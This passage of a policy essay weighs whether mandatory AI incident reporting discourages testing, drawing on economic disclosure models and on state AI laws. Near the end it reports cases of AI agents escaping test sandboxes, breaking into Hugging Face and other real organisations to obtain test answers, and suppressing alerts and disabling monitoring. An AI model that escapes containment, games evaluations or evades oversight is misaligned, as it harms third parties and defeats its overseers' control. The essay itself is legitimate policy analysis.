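A firm may also avoid testing because bad results would put off its customers. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, compared a rule that makes sellers reveal what they know with one that lets them stay silent. He found that sellers who can stay silent have too much incentive to acquire information, and that requiring sellers to disclose is socially desirable. Buyers, however, may not acquire useful information unless they can keep it to themselves. So if sellers were testing too much, a disclosure duty can reduce their testing and still be an improvement.

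*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) applies this approach to dangerous products, and its model comes closest to the critics' argument. In the model, a firm does not know how much harm its product will do but can find out at a cost that differs from firm to firm. Buyers know the average risk but cannot tell whether a firm has tested its product. Polinsky and Shavell first assume that the firm is not liable for the harm.

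In one of their numerical examples, a product costs nothing to make and is worth 5 to 90 percent of customers and 7 to the rest. It has an 80 percent chance of causing harm of 4 and a 20 percent chance of causing harm of 6, so the expected harm is 4.4 and, without a test, everyone should buy it. A test is useful to society only if it reveals a harm of 6, because the customers who value the product at 5 can then avoid a loss of 1. The social value of the test is therefore 0.2 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.18 per customer.

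Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that has not tested charges 0.6, sells to everyone and earns 0.6 per customer. A firm that tests earns 1 if the harm is 4. If the harm is 6, it can sell only to the 10 percent who value the product most, and earns 0.1. Its average profit is 0.82, so the test is worth 0.22 to the firm.

Under voluntary disclosure, the firm can hide a harm of 6. If buyers inferred nothing from silence, a silent firm would still earn 0.6. A firm that tests would then earn 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92 on average, so the test would be worth 0.32. This is a minimum, because buyers do grow suspicious of silence, which lowers an untested firm's profit and makes the test worth more. A firm whose test costs between 0.22 and 0.32 will therefore test only if it may stay silent. In this example, the extra testing is wasteful because it costs more than the 0.18 that the information could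 be worth to society.

### Why silence survives

In an earlier model by the economist Sanford Grossman, firms cannot profit from silence. Every firm knows the quality of its product, so the best of the silent firms discloses its quality to distinguish itself from the rest. The next best then does the same, and this process, which economists call unravelling, continues until buyers assume the worst of any firm that is still silent.

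Unraveling stops early in Polinsky and Shavell's model because some firms are silent only because they never tested. Suppose that testing costs 0.2 for half the firms in the example and 1 for the other half. Only the firms with the lower cost test, and they hide any harm of 6. Five out of six silent firms have then not tested, and buyers put the expected harm of a silent firm's product at 4.67, so a firm that has found a harm of 6 prefers to stay silent.

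With these costs, the test is worth 0.53 to a firm under voluntary disclosure and 0.22 under mandatory disclosure, so firms test more when disclosure is voluntary. Most of the difference comes from buyers' suspicion, which cuts the profit of an untested firm from 0.60 to 0.33. The rest comes from hiding bad news, which raises the average profit of a firm that tests from 0.82 to 0.87.

The effect of mandatory disclosure on testing depends heavily on the cost of tests. According to *How to Sell Hard Information* (2020), Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1985 that a seller tests and reveals everything if it may stay silent, but does not test at all if it must disclose the results. This is the most extreme form of the critics' argument, but it comes from a model in which tests are free.

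### Why either rule can be better

Mandatory disclosure gives buyers better information about what firms know, but firms learn more when disclosure is voluntary. Polinsky and Shavell show by example that either advantage can be larger. They change the example above by reducing the probability of the lower harm from 80 percent to 25 percent.

| | Lower harm has 80% chance | Lower harm has 25% chance |
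|---|---|---|
| Value of a test to society | 0.18 | 0.225 |
| Value to the firm, mandatory disclosure | 0.22 | 0.175 |
| Value to the firm, voluntary disclosure | 0.53 | 0.218 |
| Social welfare, mandatory disclosure | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Social welfare, voluntary disclosure | 0.70 | 0.163 |

When the product is probably safe, half the firms test whether or not they must disclose the results. If they may stay silent, firms with bad results hide them from the customers who need them, so the tests change nobody's purchase and the money spent on them is wasted. When the product is probably dangerous, most customers stay away unless a test shows that it is safe. In this case, a test that costs 0.2 is worth 0.225 to society but only 0.175 to a firm that must disclose the result, so no firm tests under mandatory disclosure. If firms may stay silent, half of them test, and those with good results reveal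 them.

The second example may be more typical in one respect. Polinsky and Shavell expect firms to test too little under mandatory disclosure, because a firm cannot capture everything its customers gain from better information. When demand is linear, a test is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society. But they could not find a simple general condition for when each rule is better.

Letting firms stay silent does better in this model only because it brings out more good news, since firms hide the bad news that the extra tests turn up. That is a weak basis for objecting to incident reports, which consist of bad news. However, the model also omits an important benefit of testing, which is that a firm might find flaws and quietly repair them. In the model, a firm cannot make its product safer after learning the test result.

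### Sellers who already suspect a problem

In *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) add repairs and the seller's prior suspicions to the analysis. They explain that Shavell's result in favour of mandatory disclosure assumes that the seller and buyer are equally well informed before any investigation. In their example, someone who has owned a house for ten years suspects that there is water under it and could hire a surveyor to find out. If the owner must disclose the survey, it will probably lower the price. Without a survey, buyers cannot tell this house from other unsurveyed houses, most of which may be dry.

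Mandatory disclosure then leads sellers who expect bad news to avoid investigating, although their houses most need repair. Sellers who expect good news investigate to prove that their houses are sound, even when the survey costs more than it is worth to society. This sharpens the chilling argument, because firms often have some idea where their problems lie.

Letting sellers stay silent does not solve the problem by itself. In Bar-Gill and Porat's basic model, only the buyer can make the repair, and only after learning exactly what is wrong. A seller who finds water and says nothing prevents the repair, so mandatory disclosure is still better overall. Voluntary disclosure can be better if the seller can make repairs before the sale, or if the buyer can take the precaution of treating the whole property. A compromise is to require disclosure only after the parties have signed the contract.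 This encourages more investigation than requiring it before the sale, and the buyer still learns about the water.

Raising the penalty for silence can also reduce disclosure, and it does so over a wide range of cases in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015). The paper models a seller who must pay damages to the buyer if someone later discovers that the seller withheld information. Buyers will pay a silent seller more if they can expect generous compensation later, so higher damages make silence more profitable. This effect depends on the buyer receiving the money, so a fine paid to a regulator would not produce it.

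### Liability and a duty to test

Polinsky and Shavell also consider firms that are liable for harm. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took too little care. In the model, every firm takes enough care to avoid liability, so customers still bear the harm and the earlier results still hold, including that either disclosure rule can be better.

Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm its product does, however careful it was. Customers know that they will be fully compensated, so the risk does not affect what they will pay for the product. The firm therefore gains nothing by hiding the risk, and the two disclosure rules are equivalent. If customers can protect themselves, for example by taking a drug only with meals, the firm gains from revealing bad news, because their precautions reduce what it has to pay. These results hold only if the firm pays for every harm. In Arlen's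 model, liability is also strict, but a firm often escapes it, and monitoring makes escape less likely.

In the model, the harm also falls on the product's buyers, and disclosure affects firms through what those buyers will pay. If a product harms bystanders instead, buyers who care only about their own losses will pay the same whatever a test shows. Without liability, a firm then gains nothing from testing under either rule, so the freedom to stay silent does not encourage it to test. The model is also of little use for analyzing confidential reports to a regulator, because customers never see them.

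Polinsky and Shavell make one recommendation that does not depend on the numbers. If the government could perfectly regulate how much firms test, it should require them to disclose the results, since the duty to disclose could no longer reduce testing. The same is true in the search model. A firm that must pay $1 million for a reported flaw expects to lose $60,000 by searching, plus the cost of the search. If the search costs $50,000, the firm will search when the expected penalty for not searching exceeds $110,000.

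But regulators have to know which tests to require. Polinsky and Shavell point out that US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one, and don't require them to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic. A firm can pass every required test and still choose not to investigate other risks, and a duty to report what it finds can discourage it from investigating them.

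## How the argument has been applied to AI incident reporting

AI law leaves developers much freedom in what they test for and how, so a chilling effect on testing could do real damage. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both call for assessments of serious risks but largely leave the methods undefined. However, the people who warn of a chilling effect in AI worry more about the plaintiffs who might obtain a report than about the regulator who receives it.

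### Lawsuits and written records

Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he asks why companies still share so few incidents after eight years. He argues that a plaintiff needs a harm to sue over, and an incident record is by definition a record of harm that the plaintiff can demand in pretrial discovery. The companies that understand AI failures best are therefore the most reluctant to document them. He expects their reluctance to grow because courts have begun to treat software as a product that can be defective. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending.

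This argument is mainly about documentation. McGregor says many companies collect user complaints, bug reports and flagged model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes as incident records without using the words "harm" or "incident". A firm that logs a bug has still found it, so the loss is mostly to outsiders who could have learned from a franker record. He advises companies to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. That may be difficult, since routine safety paperwork does not become privileged just because a lawyer handles it.

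Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, makes a looser version of the argument in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). He warns that disclosure mandates can backfire by producing information of little use, and that incident reports could lead to litigation. He does not predict that firms will stop looking for flaws, and he would accept a narrower system for critical incidents. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national incident database, replies that good reporting lowers the risk of litigation, because a company that took part in safety monitoring and made improvements has the documents it needs to show in court that it acted reasonably.

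Her reply holds for a firm that fixed what it found and faces a negligence claim. Proof of care is no defence under strict liability. If the firm did not fix the flaw, the same documents help the plaintiff.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting systems in nine US industries and found that people and companies commonly give fear of liability as a reason for not reporting. In one survey they cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from discovery. The survey asked about reporting, though, so it provides little evidence about whether physicians would look for mistakes. Wei and Heim also warn that firms expecting litigation may deliberately keep fewer records.

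Wei and Heim also cite a 2023 study which found that state laws requiring companies to report data breaches to the attorney general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1 percent on average. That reduction is hard to reconcile with a large chilling effect. But stolen data is often discovered even if the company doesn't look for the theft, whereas a flaw in an unreleased AI model may go unnoticed unless the developer looks for it.

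Several writers propose safe harbors. Participants at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted legal protection for people who disclose a danger before a fix exists, because developers, evaluators and governments may otherwise suppress the information. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend protecting good-faith safety research and auditing only if the auditors follow established best practices. They also want to avoid a gap in liability, which is a danger with any protection that a firm gets without conditions.

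### Rewarding firms that skip the assessment

Arnold and Llerena, who support stronger duties, give the version of the argument closest to the economic models in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). They consider a law that requires a company to report only what comes up in a risk assessment. If the law sets no minimum content for the assessment, the company gains by doing a superficial one or none at all.

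Arnold and Llerena's main remedy is to set minimum requirements. This is close to Polinsky and Shavell's recommendation and has the same limit, since a firm can still avoid any test beyond the minimum. They would also let companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that a company does not suffer for finding a problem first. Wei and Heim note that anonymity can make it difficult or impossible for investigators to follow up. Anonymity may also give companies very little protection in an industry with so few leading developers.

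They also favour periodic reports over reports tied to a model's release, because a release deadline encourages companies to rush their assessments. For urgent incidents, a company could send a short notice first and the details later.

McGregor, Arnold and Llerena do not mention Arlen's 1994 paper or Kaplow and Shavell's, and neither do Wei and Heim in their main text. They all repeat the argument but omit the conditions in the earlier papers' models, such as how heavily the law punishes a firm that never looked for flaws. Whether mandatory disclosure deters detection depends on those conditions, so the argument has to be checked against what each law requires.

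### What the state laws make reportable

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most advanced ("frontier") AI models to report any "critical safety incident". California's law took effect in January 2026, and the other two will follow at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Arnold and Llerena explain that all three laws define the term identically. Three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

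| What the developer finds | Does it have to report? |
|---|---|
| A dangerous capability, with no harm and no deception | No |
| Deception in a test designed to elicit it | No, if it causes no harm |
| Deception in another kind of test, or in everyday use inside the company | Only if it subverts controls or monitoring and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| An injury or larger harm that fits one of the other three categories | Yes |

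Most planned safety tests therefore cannot produce a reportable finding, so the duty gives developers almost no reason to avoid them. If anything, it encourages tests designed to elicit deception, because a developer that discovers the same behaviour by accident might have to report it.

The duty is more likely to discourage two other activities: monitoring AI agents during ordinary work inside the company, where any deception falls outside an evaluation, and investigating strange events after they happen. A developer must report deception only if the deception demonstrates increased catastrophic risk, which the developer may not know until it has investigated. Arnold and Llerena object that the law should not require a company to have this information beforehand, because reports are supposed to produce it. They would base the duty on simpler facts, such as an unexpected event or a security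 failure. This broader duty might discourage investigation less, because a company could not avoid it by leaving the analysis unfinished.

California also requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models and to send the state quarterly summaries, according to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*. The law does not specify what developers must disclose about these deployments. This duty resembles the one that Arnold and Llerena criticise, except that a developer that wants to avoid finding flaws cannot skip the assessment, only do it superficially. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that revealing how much autonomy internal models have could attract scrutiny from regulators, but argue that developers still benefit from finding worrying uses before these lead to serious incidents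 or enforcement.

### Who sees a report, and what silence costs

In California, developers report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to *The Courtesy Regime*, by the blogger harmoniousdiscourse, they have 15 days from discovering an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Because the deadline runs from discovery, a developer does not have to report an incident it has not detected.

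SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law, so a plaintiff cannot get one just by asking the agency. The exemption does not create a privilege, however, and a plaintiff can still request the developer's own records in discovery. Those records would usually matter more than the report, since the state laws require a report to include little beyond a date and a brief summary.

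The search model can be used to estimate roughly how much the duty adds to the cost of knowing about a flaw. SB 53 sets no penalty for an incident that a developer reports on time. But suppose reporting would lead to an expensive lawsuit, and the state has a 10 percent chance of discovering a concealed incident. Concealment would add an expected fine of at most $100,000. Since the developer can conceal the incident, the duty raises the cost of knowing by no more than that. SB 53's heaviest obligations fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, for which $100,000 is very little.

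The fine alone is therefore unlikely to stop a large developer from looking for flaws, or to make it report a flaw that could lead to a costly lawsuit. Being caught concealing a flaw could cost more than the fine, especially if an employee revealed the concealment and a court awarded punitive damages. But those costs depend on what the developer knew and did, which a plaintiff could raise even if the law didn't require incident reporting.

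### Why testing an AI model is both preventive and policing

Testing a model before release, like other product testing, is prevention if the developer can fix the flaws the test finds, and policing if a flaw remains and the test leaves a record of it.

The balance between the two depends on how well developers can repair their models. Wei and Heim note that a developer can patch a security hole, whereas safety failures in AI are probabilistic and harder to fix in the model itself. Retraining may make a behaviour rarer without eliminating it. The developer then knows about a remaining flaw, much like the firm with the $5 million repair. Testing is more clearly preventive when the developer has a cheap alternative to repair, such as blocking a feature or keeping the model off the internet.

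### Protected testing in Texas and voluntary reporting in Congress

Texas protects firms that find their own violations of its AI law. The Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), passed in 2025, bans a short list of practices, such as developing an AI system meant to encourage self-harm or crime. A firm sued by the state attorney general has a defence if it discovered the violation through its own testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

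The Texas defence directly addresses the chilling effect and is more generous than the privilege for lenders' self-tests. A lender has to correct the problem and remains liable for it, whereas the Texas defence removes liability under the Act and does not itself require the firm to report or repair anything. Guerrero and Innes linked sweeping immunity of this kind to more pollution. The effect in Texas is probably small, however, because most of the bans apply only to intentional conduct, which firms rarely need tests to detect. The defence also does not protect the firm from an injured customer's lawsuit under other laws.

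H.R. 9333, introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define terms such as "hazard", "failure" and "security incident" and set up a path to federal incident reporting. McGregor welcomes the bill's voluntary starting point and suggests beginning with security incidents, which governments and companies already have experience sharing.

Voluntary reporting cannot deter firms from looking for flaws in the way critics of mandates fear, because a firm may keep any finding to itself, but getting firms to report is difficult. The widely admired US Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it and removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator cannot use the reports for enforcement, with some exceptions. But Wei and Heim report that when the railroad regulator set up a similar programme, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 railroads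 joined. They doubt that AI developers would be as cooperative as airlines, because developers compete hard and already share little.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the attack had come from its own models. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

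OpenAI may have had no legal duty to disclose any of this. Arnold and Llerena find that, of the definition's four categories, the three concerning harm do not apply. The fourth involves deception, and the models may have deceived OpenAI or simply used every available means to solve the task. The test was meant to elicit hacking, but not an attack on a real company, so the exclusion for evaluations arguably does not apply. The hardest condition to meet is materially increased catastrophic risk, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

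OpenAI's disclosure is weak evidence that developers will volunteer bad news, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public and outsiders were trying to work out which model was responsible. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI made the connection.

Anthropic's response is more informative. On July 23 it began searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reviewed 141,006 test runs and by the next day had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had reached the internet and broken into the systems of real organisations. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins, so it could probably have kept the incidents quiet, but it published them on July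 30.

The evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about three months, and a search found it in two days. A critic could take the delay as a sign that developers prefer not to look. Anthropic says that neither it nor the contractor running the test environment knew that a misconfiguration had left the environment connected to the internet. Either way, the search began because a competitor, OpenAI, had disclosed a problem. In the search model, that disclosure raised Anthropic's estimate of *q*, the probability that it had a flaw to find. Single-firm economic models leave out this benefit of disclosure, which could offset some of the chilling effect if reports reach other developers.

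Two companies are a small and self-selected sample. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. When disclosure is voluntary, harmoniousdiscourse adds, nobody can tell a laboratory that has had no incidents from one that keeps them secret. Both disclosures came before anyone had sued over the breach, so they are not evidence of how developers behave once they expect a lawsuit.

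In August, OpenAI asked California to go beyond incident reporting and require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation (Fortune, 2026). This duty would remove much of a developer's freedom to remain ignorant of such incidents, and it would also bind OpenAI's competitors.

### What California's lawsuit adds

On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach. He calls the company a public nuisance and wants a court to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (quoted in Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

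California Attorney General Bonta uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. He cites OpenAI's statement that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it as proof of alarming gaps in the company's monitoring. He also cites an October report in which OpenAI said that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. McGregor warned about this use of disclosures, and other developers' lawyers have probably noticed it.

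But Bonta also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. If courts accept that claim, the penalty for a flaw that the firm never looked for, *u* in the search model, also rises, which gives developers a stronger reason to search.

A developer could respond to both parts of the complaint by monitoring its models more closely and publishing less about what it finds. That would leave everyone outside the company worse off, but it would not reduce detection, and a mandatory duty could limit it. OpenAI published its findings voluntarily. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that under voluntary reporting, companies that offer information face more scrutiny than those that do not cooperate. A duty covering such incidents would require the quieter companies to report them as well.
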